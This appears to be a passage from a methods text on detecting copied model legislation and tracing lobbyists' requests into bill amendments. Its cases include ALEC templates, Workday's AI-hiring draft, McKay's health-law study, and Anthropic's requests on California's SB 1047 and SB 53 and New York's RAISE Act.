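People also disagree about what counts as a match. For *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021), Kim, Griggs and colleagues had pairs of readers sort passages from congressional bills into five classes, from identical to unrelated. After some joint practice, two readers chose the same class about 89% of the time. They agreed least about passages that shared some text but less than half.

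### Earlier counts of copied bills

The best-known source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. Its committees, made up of companies and mostly Republican state legislators, draft the bills. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, reported that companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, while legislators paid $50. In return, legislators got finished bills, research, and expert witnesses to testify for them.

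Hertel-Fernandez used a leaked ALEC document from 1995 to count 231 state laws that year based on the group's templates. The count may be too high, because ALEC compiled the list and was promoting itself to its corporate members as a good investment. The pattern across states is more informative. A statistical model predicted that a legislature whose members spent the least time on policy would enact 14 ALEC bills, compared with about two where members spent the most.

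Ideology mattered too. In the most conservative state, the least professional legislature would enact 11 more ALEC bills than the most professional one, but in the most liberal state the gap would be only three. Hall and Deardorff's theory of legislative subsidy predicts this pattern, since free drafting mainly helps legislators who already want the bill. The pattern is also a selection effect, because conservative legislators might have written similar laws without ALEC, only more slowly. Hertel-Fernandez accepts that the documents can't show how much companies changed policy.

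Later findings differ on which legislators copy model bills. LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* describes Mary Kroeger's finding that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both researchers found that conservatives copied ALEC more.

Software made much larger counts possible.

| Study | Texts compared | Matches found |
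|---|---|---|
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | Nearly 1,000 leaked business proposals and state bills from 1995 to 2013 | 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones |
| *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) | About 2,400 model texts and over 500,000 state bills | 14,137 matches between a template and a bill; 45,405 between two bills |
| Center for Public Integrity and partners (2019) | Over 2,100 templates and nearly 1 million bills | At least 10,000 introduced bills, of which more than 2,100 became law |

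According to Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, bills copied from business templates made up about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of those enacted, so they were no more likely to become law than other bills.

*The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) used a search engine to find likely pairs and then the Smith-Waterman algorithm to compare them. It found three times as many matches between pairs of introduced bills as between model bills and introduced bills. This doesn't prove that legislators copy one another more than they copy lobbyists, because it had far more introduced bills than model bills to match. DSSG, the data science fellowship that built the tool, designed it to flag matches for people to investigate, not to settle where a bill came from.

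"Copy, Paste, Legislate" was a 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The newspapers' software scored each bill out of 100, based on the longest string of words it shared with a template and the number of shorter shared strings. The reporters counted only bills that scored at least 80. In its account of the method, the Center for Public Integrity estimates that another 10,000 bills with lower scores were probably copies too. The published total therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, which the reporters set cautiously.

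More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. But legislators also copied templates for taxing sugary drinks, registering sex offenders and helping members of the military to vote.

The reporters then asked more than 50 sponsors where their bills came from. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation. Twenty didn't know the source or said they had written at least part of the bill, and five insisted that the bill was their own work even though passages matched a template almost word for word. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, was surprised to learn that his name was on 72 copied bills. He was the main sponsor of only one, and had co-sponsored the rest after reading short memos that left out who wrote the bills.

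### Copying that the software misses

Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings as a young legislator. According to Hertel-Fernandez, he would "disguise them a little bit" and then declare them his own. The methods above would still detect copied text after light edits, but they would miss a bill that had been thoroughly rewritten.

Kim and colleagues tried to solve this by training language models on 4,721 hand-labelled pairs of passages, along with artificial pairs made by deleting, swapping and replacing words. The models learned to recognise the same idea expressed in a different order or in different words. Furnas adapted the Smith-Waterman algorithm to compare meanings as well as exact words. These methods catch more copying, but they make it harder to tell a disguised copy from two independent attempts to solve the same problem.

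Sometimes the model bill is secret. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (Burgess, Giraudy and Adar) describes LobbyBack, a program that finds groups of similar bills and reconstructs the text they seem to share. An investigator could use the reconstruction to look for the original, which might be another state's law rather than a lobbyist's draft.

### The Workday draft

Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen job applicants, so laws on AI in hiring affect the company and its customers. In March 2024 The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported on a Workday draft bill, marked confidential, that had apparently reached many state lawmakers and their aides. The draft's central provisions closely resembled those of bills introduced that January and February in New York, Washington, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Illinois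 and California.

Critics worried most about a clause that limited the draft to tools that a company had developed and marketed to control an important decision about someone, or had "specifically modified to be the controlling factor" in one. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this a "loophole that swallows the entire law". An employer could avoid the rules, including the duty to tell applicants about the tool, by saying that a manager made the final choice. The draft also didn't require independent audits that might contradict the employer, and it gave workers no right to sue.

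Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses AI's advice and remains accountable. It also defended impact assessments, which developers and employers carry out on their own tools, as "tried and tested". It pointed out that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance with the state's bill.

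The sponsors who spoke publicly acknowledged Workday's role. State senator James Maroney, who sponsored Connecticut's bill, said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft. Clyde Shavers, a Washington representative, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies, and had spoken to a California legislator whose bill Workday supported. He wanted to spare companies conflicting state laws. In California, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced her bill with a quotation from Workday's lobbyist Chandler Morse, who was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

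Maroney later objected to articles accusing him of promoting "industry-written bills". He pointed out that the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, was paying for advertisements against the legislation (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024, *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*). He also said he had worked with academics and civil society as well as industry. The advertisements show that the industry as a whole hadn't got what it wanted, but not that Workday's clause was harmless, since one company can get a favourable clause into a bill that others want to defeat.

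It is harder to establish how the wording got into the bills than to establish that they resemble each other. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. If that is right, legislators there may have taken the language from another state. BCLP's *2023 state by state artificial intelligence legislation snapshot* also shows the "controlling factor" phrase in an earlier California bill, AB 331, from January 2023, before The Record's story. Workday may have helped with that bill too, or the company's lawyers may have borrowed the phrase from it.

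The phrase did not last in California either. Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill began with "controlling factor", according to the National Law Review's *California Seeks to Regulation Employer Use of AI*, but a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) shows that the bill used "substantial factor" by July. Pluribus News reported that the bill eventually lost the support of Workday and Microsoft. A legislator who introduces a company's wording may still be willing to abandon it.

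### The ACLU and Brown University study

Pham and colleagues tested whether software would find the same bills as The Record's reporters. They searched for AI terms in state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, then removed budget bills and bills that mentioned AI only in passing. This left 1,804 bills, 240 of them federal.

They compared these bills with three templates: the Workday draft; the Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published in December 2023; and ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, finished in August 2024. The table shows how many bills had at least ten sentences that matched each template.

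| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where legislators introduced the bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), New York (2), Massachusetts (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Washington, Oklahoma and Rhode Island (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

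The civil-rights template had more matches than the company's. One was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the template almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security. The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU both endorsed that bill, so the ACLU had a stake in one of the templates it was studying. But the same thresholds applied to all three templates, and if copying is taken as a sign of undue influence, the results are unfavorable to the ACLU's side.

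The 25 matches make up at most 1.4% of the sample. That understates the rate of copying among comparable bills, because about 30% of the sample dealt mainly with setting up task forces. Even if all 25 belonged to the study's group of 319 bills on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, they would make up only about 8% of it. Most legislators who wrote such bills either didn't use these three templates or changed the wording too much for the software to detect.

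The counts for different templates aren't strictly comparable. Ten sentences might be a fifth of a short template but only a twentieth of a long one, so a bill can match a long template while leaving out nearly all of it.

A more serious problem is that matching text doesn't show who copied whom. Four bills from 2023 matched the Lawyers' Committee template, which came out in December of that year. Unless their sponsors had seen an early draft, most of these bills probably didn't copy it. The committee may have borrowed from the bills, or they may all have borrowed from something older. Pham and colleagues raise the same problem with the three 2023 bills that matched Workday's draft. They don't know when Workday shared the draft with legislators, so they can't say whether it influenced the bills or the bills influenced it.

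The fall in Workday matches, from five to one, also has several possible explanations. Pham and colleagues suggest that news coverage and campaigns against the template may have put legislators off. Unions were still campaigning in 2026, when the Communications Workers of America warned legislators about "Workday Bills" in its own template, *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026). But the 2025 figures cover only part of the year, and some legislators may have begun copying Colorado's AI Act, which passed in May 2024, instead of the template. With numbers this small, two or three sponsors could account for the whole change.

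### The Connecticut bill that fell below the threshold

The software found most of the bills in The Record's report, plus one from Oklahoma that the reporters hadn't mentioned. It missed Maroney's bill in Connecticut, SB 2. The Record reported that key language in SB 2 matched the Workday draft almost word for word, but the bill had too few matching sentences for the study to count it.

This might have happened for two technical reasons. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney was still revising his when the reporters read it. They also trimmed bills longer than 5,000 words, keeping the opening and the passages around AI terms, which could have removed some copied sentences.

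The third possible reason is more important because better data wouldn't fix it. The method weights every sentence equally, but legislators and lobbyists care about some more than others. If one bill copied 12 sentences about how to file an impact assessment and another copied only the "controlling factor" clause, the software would flag the first and miss the second. Yet the second would give the company what it most wanted, because that clause decides which tools the law covers.

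Lowering the threshold to one sentence would flag the second bill, but also many bills that didn't copy the draft. The Future of Privacy Forum found that rules for AI in "consequential decisions" were the most common approach in state AI bills in 2024. That is good reason to expect similar definitions in bills whose sponsors had never seen Workday's draft.

A better approach would be to read the template first, choose the few clauses that matter most to whoever wrote it, and search for each one separately in every version of every bill, looking for paraphrases as well as exact copies. Rare wording is the most useful. "Controlling factor" is better evidence of a link to the draft than "consequential decision", but it also appears in AB 331, so it could have come from California.

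### From copied words to capture

When the dates are known, copied language can show where a clause came from and how it spread. Copied mistakes are especially helpful. If a Rhode Island bill repeated a numbering error that appeared in an Illinois bill but not in Workday's draft, the wording almost certainly came through Illinois. Emails are even better evidence. In 2017 the office of Robin Vos, the speaker of Wisconsin's Assembly, sent drafting staff a document and asked for it to be "drafted as stated". The Center for Public Integrity found that the document contained a model bill on campus speech from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank.

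Knowing who wrote a clause doesn't tell us what it will do. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp point out in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislation* that the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance first appeared in Congress in Republican bills from 1993, although the Act was a Democratic law. Democrats could adopt the idea without Republicans having captured them. Similarly, a legislator may copy a company's definition because it is the clearest one available.

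States also copy one another deliberately. Maroney ran a working group of legislators from several states who wanted their AI laws to be consistent, and he had earlier sponsored a privacy law that many states copied. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Axios that companies were helping legislators write what became model bills, and that complying isn't too difficult when states copy them. Consistency can save companies money without weakening anyone's protection. But copying also lets a company that persuades one influential legislator affect laws in states where it has never hired a lobbyist.

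Honest legislators copy so often that reuse alone is only weak evidence of capture. The changes a sponsor made before introducing the bill are more informative. A sponsor who kept Workday's definitions but added independent audits would have been using the draft as a starting point. A sponsor who deleted only the duties that cost the company money, and kept everything that protected it, would look much more like a captured legislator.

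A sponsor who doesn't know where a clause came from, or can't explain what it does, hasn't judged it by the bill's public purpose. This may be laziness rather than capture, especially in a state where members have almost no staff. It is more suspicious if a labour lawyer or a civil-rights group had explained the clause's loophole to the sponsor in writing and got no answer.

Researchers could also test whether a company's presentation spread its wording. A Workday executive addressed Maroney's working group on 1 March 2024, and some members presumably missed the meeting. Suppose that 20 members who attended and 20 who didn't later introduced bills on AI in hiring, and that eight of the first group but only two of the second used the "controlling factor" clause. The presentation would be a likely cause of the difference, provided the two groups had written similar bills before the meeting.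 That comparison is needed because members who already favoured Workday's approach might have been keener to attend.

Even a clear result would show only that Workday influenced the bills. To call it capture, a researcher would need evidence that the clause made the bills worse for the public, which depends partly on how managers use hiring software. Workday's distinction between advice and control is real if managers regularly reject the candidates the software recommends, but if they accept its ranking 99 times out of 100, the clause would exempt tools that effectively make the hiring decision.

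## Tracing a company's request into the text of a bill

Amendment tracing starts with what each interested party asked for, and when, then checks what happened to the bill's text afterwards. It can detect a request to delete a section or raise a number, which software that looks for copied wording can't, because the company has supplied no wording to copy.

### How to trace an amendment

1. Choose a public-interest benchmark before reading the amendments.
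2. Collect dated requests from every side, including companies, trade associations, advocacy groups, academics and other officials.
3. Compare each version of the bill with the next and list every change, even those nobody seems to have requested.
4. Match the requests to the changes, and record whether legislators adopted, partly adopted or refused each one.
5. Judge whether each change moved the bill toward the benchmark or away from it.

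An investigator who starts with an amendment and looks for a company that wanted it will miss the requests that lawmakers refused, so any company will look powerful.

The comparison also has to use the right versions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions of SB 1047 dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August 2024, among others. A letter from late July could only have influenced the August versions. Someone who compared the bill's first version with its last might credit that letter with a change legislators made in June.

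A letter shows that a company had made its request by the letter's date, but its lobbyist may have made the same point earlier by telephone. An amendment that came before the letter therefore weakens the case that the company caused the amendment, but does not rule it out.

### Getting what you asked for

Political scientists call the result of this matching *preference attainment*, the extent to which a policy ends up where a group wanted it. A simple version counts a partly adopted request as half:

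*attainment = (adopted + ½ × partly adopted) ÷ all requests*

A group can score highly without having influenced anything. Suppose a company makes ten requests, and the bill's author had already decided to make six of those changes. The company scores 60%, but the bill would have been the same if it had requested nothing. A group can also raise its score by requesting only changes it expects to happen, or lower it by adding extreme demands that it plans to give up in negotiation. A company that stops a rival's amendment may get no credit, because the text doesn't change.

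Comparing requests from different sources can help distinguish capture from expertise-seeking. In an invented example, a committee receives 60 requests of similar difficulty: 20 made by both companies and independent engineers, 20 by companies alone, and 20 by engineers alone. It grants 12 of the shared requests, six (30%) of those from companies alone, and two (10%) of those from engineers alone. Granting the shared requests is weak evidence of capture, since they had independent support. The gap between 30% and 10% is more worrying because it suggests that the committee cared who was asking. It could still have an innocent cause, such as companies explaining their requests better.

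### McKay's study of the Affordable Care Act

Amy McKay, the political scientist who studied lobbyists' donations during the drafting of the 2010 US health insurance law, also traced requests into that law's amendments. McKay gathered the written positions of 866 groups and the 564 amendments senators offered in committee, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*. For *Fundraising for Favors* (2018), McKay used plagiarism-detection software to compare the groups' letters with the amendments and found similar, sometimes identical, wording. McKay then checked which groups had given money to the senators who offered the matching amendments, or had hosted fundraising events for them.

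A campaign contribution raised the predicted chance that a group would get an amendment it wanted from 7% to 26%. Hosting a fundraiser multiplied the odds of getting one by almost four. *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, a conference abstract by McKay, described the hosts as four times more likely to see their requests introduced, but odds and probabilities are slightly different. If a group had a 7% chance without a fundraiser, its odds were about 0.075. Multiplying those odds by four gives 0.30, or a probability of 23%, which is a little over three times the original chance.

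The matches are very good evidence that senators' offices used the lobbyists' letters, but it is harder to show that the money was the reason. A match would look the same if a senator had read a sensible letter and agreed with it, although a review from the Independent Institute calls the software's results "an excellent measure of influence". McKay's statistical models adjusted for how closely the senator and the group agreed ideologically, which removes part of the selection effect, but they can't easily adjust for narrower commitments. For example, a senator from a rural state may care intensely about small hospitals, and a hospital association would naturally both raise money for that senator and supply the draft. Hall and Deardorff would predict this pattern if lobbyists were subsidising their allies' work.

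McKay found that contributions had a larger effect when legislators showed no strong preference of their own, which counts against the subsidy explanation. A subsidy only helps legislators who already care about an issue, so the effect should have been largest among them. A further test would be to look at bills the senators had sponsored in earlier years. If those who offered a donor's amendment had never shown an interest in the subject before the fundraiser, the subsidy explanation would become much less plausible.

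Offering an amendment doesn't necessarily change the law. Most of these amendments never entered the bill, and a senator can please a donor by offering one that is sure to fail. McKay therefore also measured how much of what each group wanted appeared in the bill at two stages. In the chairman's draft, which the committee started from, groups that had contributed to committee members got 41%, compared with 22% for groups that hadn't. In the version the committee finally reported, the figures were 43% and 26%.

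The gap was 19 percentage points before the committee's amendments and 17 points after them. If the figures are comparable, donors gained their advantage before any senator offered an amendment in public, and the amendments did not increase it. The chairman's staff may have rewarded donors while writing the draft, or donors may have been large, well-informed groups whose requests were easier to accept. An investigator who looked only at amendments would miss whatever happened during drafting.

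McKay (2022), in *Stealth Lobbying*, added data from legislators' schedules and found that lobbyists who gave money were also more likely to get meetings. The publisher quotes the political scientist Beth Leech calling the book the best evidence yet of the "smoking gun" of influence. A single matching amendment isn't a smoking gun in the process-tracing sense, because honest senators borrow wording too. McKay's statistics are stronger evidence because they show that, across hundreds of amendments, borrowing was correlated with money even between senators and groups with similar views.

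### Fifteen requests on SB 1047

SB 1047 is too small a case for McKay's statistics, but it is unusually well documented. On 23 July 2024 Anthropic sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a list of the changes it wanted. The committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted. The bill's sponsors explained most of the amendments in writing, and on 21 August Anthropic gave its own account of the changes it had obtained.

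The table matches the requests in Anthropic's July letter (2024) to the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The reasons in the table come from *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill.

| Anthropic's request | Final text | Result | Sponsor's reason |
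|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Quality is relevant but not conclusive | Adopted | Helps to decide whether a developer took reasonable care |
| Drop the rule requiring uniform prices | Dropped | Adopted | Startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences |
| Remove criminal penalties such as perjury | Removed | Adopted | The bill should create no new criminal liability |
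| Publish redacted safety plans instead of filing them with a new agency | Developers publish them, and the attorney general can see the full versions | Adopted | The new agency no longer existed |
| Stop the bill from blocking outside tests of unassessed models | Exempts use solely for "reasonable evaluation" | Adopted | None |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or false plans and imminent danger | Fines need harm or imminent danger, but courts can order compliance in other cases | Partly | Concern about premature enforcement |
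| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, the new agency | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main duties | Partly | Too much institutional overhead |
| Relax the demand for precise, repeatable tests | Developers record tests before release instead of before training, in enough detail to repeat them | Partly | Developers can't always specify tests in advance |
| Remove whistleblower duties involving contractors | Contractors can use the developer's reporting process | Partly | None |
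| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million minimum, without the 10% rule | Partly | Protects open-source developers |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | No longer mentions deletion, but doesn't add secure storage | Partly | Matches existing law on court orders |
| Drop identity checks on cloud-computing customers | Kept | Refused | None |
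| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of a safety plan | Broader protection kept | Refused | None |
| Exclude military uses and remove the catch-all category of harm | Catch-all kept, with no general military exclusion | Refused | None |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours kept | Refused | None |

Anthropic got five requests in full, six in part and four not at all, so its attainment was (5 + 3) ÷ 15, or 53%. In its August letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) similarly described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". In its July letter, the company had separated six main changes from nine minor ones, and attainment was about the same for each group (50% and 56%).

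### Who caused the August amendments?

People described the same amendments very differently. TechCrunch described legislators as "taking advice from Anthropic" in the headline of *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the main concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". Calvin described the amendments as the result of conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California still thought the bill deserved a veto if it passed in its existing form, Pluribus News reported on the day of the committee's vote.

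Wiener's statement is the best evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill, since the author of a bill knows why it changed. But Wiener had a reason to exaggerate the company's role. Opponents were calling the bill hostile to the industry, and it would look more moderate if a leading developer had helped write it.

The timing weakens the claim for several amendments. In June, five weeks before Anthropic's letter, Wiener promised to keep working on enforcement, whistleblower protections and the structure of the board overseeing the new agency, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). He also promised to place CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, within California's university system. The August amendments addressed all four subjects. Anthropic didn't put enforcement on the agenda, but it may have influenced the details, since Wiener's promises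 didn't say how enforcement would change.

The enforcement terms don't match Anthropic's request either. The company wanted the state to be able to act against a developer that published no safety plan or lied about one, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the final text, the main fines applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent danger. For other violations, the attorney general could still ask a court to order the developer to comply. The amendment was gentler on fines than Anthropic had asked for, so either someone else must have wanted it or Wiener must have gone further than he needed to.

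Other changes made the bill stricter. The June version required audits from 2028, while the final one required them from 2026. The August amendments also let a state agency write binding rules for auditors, which Anthropic listed among its remaining concerns. Whether the final bill was "weakened" overall depends on how these changes weigh against the lost fines and the abolished agency.

### Did anyone without a stake want the same changes?

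A company's request is less suspicious if people with nothing to gain also made it. For most of the August amendments, the published record doesn't show anyone disinterested asking for the change. Earlier that month, before the bill was amended, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to legislative leaders in support of it, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. They evidently didn't think the bill needed a smaller agency or lighter enforcement to be worth passing, but their letter doesn't show that they would have opposed the amendments.

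Some requests need little expert support. The uniform pricing rule had no obvious connection with catastrophic risk, and removing it did not harm the bill's safety aims. Calvin's explanation for the change to testing is also easy to check, because an independent engineer could say whether developers can list every useful test before a model exists.

The clause on fine-tuning is more troubling because the committee's staff, who had no financial stake, had worried that the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 computing operations was too high, so in June the committee gave a state agency the power to change it. The August amendment added a permanent minimum of $10 million that no agency could lower.

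This minimum would have made no difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the bill's main thresholds suggest, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, well above the minimum. The minimum would have started to matter if computing became much cheaper, or if the agency tried to lower the threshold below about 10^25 operations. The amendment limited the power that the committee had created two months earlier to address its staff's concern.

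That change departs from a stated benchmark in a direction that a developer had requested in writing, but it isn't clear evidence of capture. Students, volunteers and small companies also fine-tune models, and almost none of them spend $10 million. Wiener refused the part of Anthropic's version that would have exempted more people, under which someone fine-tuning a model that had cost $1 billion to train could have spent $100 million before taking on any duties.

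The same amendment seems to have created a gap that nobody requested in a published letter. The bill required developers to take precautions over "covered model derivatives", which include fine-tuned copies of their models. In the final text, a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The committee's staff had been worried specifically about cheap fine-tuning. Calvin's overview doesn't mention the gap, which was probably a drafting mistake. An investigator who looked only for changes that companies had requested would have missed it.

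Newsom's veto in September also changes the scores. In August, OpenAI had written to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. The August amendments gave OpenAI almost nothing and Anthropic half of the changes it had requested. The veto then gave OpenAI the outcome it wanted on the bill and left Anthropic's successful requests with no legal effect. Neither company's score shows whether it influenced Newsom.

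### SB 53 and the working group's report

For SB 53, the benchmark is the report of the working group that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Senator Scott Wiener's office states in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the group. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) supports a more qualified claim. The committee lists a dozen ways the legislature had narrowed the bill since the committee first approved it 10–0, and says these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The table compares some of the late changes with the passages of the group's report that the committee quoted or described.

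| Late change to SB 53 | Working group's position | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Removed independent audits | Stressed independent evaluation | Away |
| Raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million | Cautioned against thresholds based on the developer | Away |
| Took away the attorney general's power to update who is covered, and let a state department advise the legislature instead | Wanted ways to update the thresholds and to change what they measure | Somewhat away |
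| Removed whistleblower protection for contractors | Suggested protecting reports about a broader range of activities | Probably away |
| Let the public report incidents as well as requiring developers to | Recommended combining compulsory and voluntary reports | Toward |
| Sent summaries of risks from companies' internal use of models to the state, but kept them from the public | Considered oversight of internal use critical, but wanted careful disclosure of specific weaknesses | Mixed |
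| Cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million | None that the committee cited | Unclear |

The committee pointed out that the change to contractors' protection excludes outside auditors and "red-teamers", specialists whom companies hire to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. This matters because these people are among the most likely to notice a problem.

The higher revenue threshold shows why an investigator needs to know who "the opposition" was. The change does not match what the bill's main industry critics asked for, though it looks like a concession to industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to any revenue test, and quoted the working group in support. If a company caused the change, it was probably one that earned between $100 million and $500 million a year, or an investor in such companies, and an investigator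 would need to find its request. Wiener may instead have raised the threshold without being asked, to answer the complaint that safety laws hurt startups.

The same trade associations lost several other arguments. They wanted at least 60 days for companies to correct a violation before facing a fine, no separate whistleblower law for AI companies, and a clear statement that developers aren't responsible for models that others have substantially changed. They also called the $1 million fine excessive, although the legislature had just reduced it by 90%. They did get less detailed disclosures, and they thanked Wiener for that change.

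Anthropic's 2024 list looks more successful when compared with SB 53. In 2024 the legislature refused to give developers 15 days to report an incident, but in 2025 it agreed, with a 24-hour limit for imminent dangers. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, as Anthropic had wanted. SB 53 also requires no identity checks on cloud customers. Most importantly, it follows the first two parts of the framework Anthropic had proposed: companies must publish safety plans of their own design, and the state mainly enforces publication, honesty and compliance with those plans.

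But SB 53 leaves out the third part, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. That part would have made a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to it. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that transparency alone might let companies publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. A year later it supported SB 53, which is close to that description, although companies can be fined under it for breaking their own plans. Anthropic may have decided that a modest law was better than another veto, or it may have been content to lose the costly part of its own proposal.

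These similarities don't show that Anthropic wrote SB 53's main ideas. The working group also recommended transparency, and Newsom had rejected a stricter bill, so any of these three influences would have led to much the same text. To separate them, a researcher would look for provisions on which Anthropic and the working group disagreed and check which of them the legislature followed. Independent audits can't serve as this test, because both had spoken well of outside auditing. The revenue threshold is a better test, because Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies in its letter of support, while the working group was wary of such thresholds. The legislature sided with Anthropic. But the bill already contained the exemptions when Anthropic wrote that letter, so the letter can't show that Anthropic had asked for them.

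### How independent was the working group?

A benchmark is of little use if the industry shaped it. Newsom chose the group's three leaders after vetoing one safety bill: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had co-founded an AI company, and Chayes had spent much of her career at Microsoft. This background is a reason to examine each recommendation separately, but it does not show that the leaders favoured industry.

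Industry ties can't easily explain the report's emphasis on independent evaluation, but they might explain its warning about thresholds based on a developer's size. The group may have taken this view from Newsom's veto message or from the trade associations, which both made similar arguments in 2024. The group also had new evidence for the view, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, and the report used DeepSeek as its example.

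Researchers could apply amendment tracing to the report. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and issued the final version in June. If the changes between the two versions mostly followed developers' comments, SB 53's critics would have a good reason to choose another benchmark. If the group accepted comments from companies, academics and advocacy groups at similar rates, the report would be a stronger benchmark.

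### RAISE after the legislature had passed it

Most of the bargaining reflected in the final terms of New York's RAISE Act took place after the legislature voted. New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards, as Governor Kathy Hochul did in December 2025. The table compares the bill that both houses passed in June with the version agreed in December.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
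|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dangerous models | Banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Companies with the main duties | Defined by spending on computing | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
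| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Companies had publicly criticised some of these provisions. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill's definitions were too broad, that the 72-hour deadline was too short, and that the state might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations. By December the fines had fallen by 90% and the definitions were closer to California's, but the deadline had not changed. Clark's complaint about the fines therefore passes the hoop test, because a company had publicly objected to them before Hochul's negotiations ended.

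California's law is another possible explanation for the changes. Between June and December, SB 53 had become law with a maximum fine of $1 million and a $500 million revenue threshold, and both numbers appeared in New York's final version. Hochul's office presented the agreement as building on California's law, and news reports said she had first proposed replacing most of the bill with California's text. A governor who wanted two large states to have similar rules would have cut the fines even if Anthropic had said nothing.

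Both explanations may be partly right. California's legislature had reduced its own maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million in response to opponents. If industry pressure caused that reduction, the companies' influence reached New York through the copied number, and a researcher who looked only at letters to Hochul would miss it.

We can learn more about the bargaining in New York from the provisions that differ from California's. Copying SB 53 would have produced a 15-day deadline, which Anthropic also preferred. New York kept 72 hours, so someone in the negotiations must have resisted the longer deadline. The new oversight office also went beyond California's law. These two provisions are evidence against the claim that companies dictated the agreement, but not against the claim that they got the ban removed. California had no such ban either, so the ban could have been left out of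 the December version because of lobbying, copying or a judgement that it was unenforceable.

### What released records can add

Companies made the requests discussed so far in letters or public statements. Freedom of information laws can reveal requests they made privately. In June 2023, TIME published a seven-page paper on the EU's AI Act that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. TIME obtained it through freedom of information requests to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws.

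At the time, EU lawmakers were considering whether to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", which would have brought them under the Act's heaviest duties. OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though people could put it to high-risk uses. It also objected to a proposed amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and set separate, lighter duties for "foundation models", the large models that other products are built on.

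Without the paper, outsiders would have known about OpenAI's public calls for AI regulation but not about these objections. The paper provides a date, an exact request and a list of recipients, so the claim that OpenAI sought a lighter law easily passes the hoop test. It also let outsiders compare the objections with the public statements of OpenAI's chief executive, who was calling for regulation around the world when TIME published its story.

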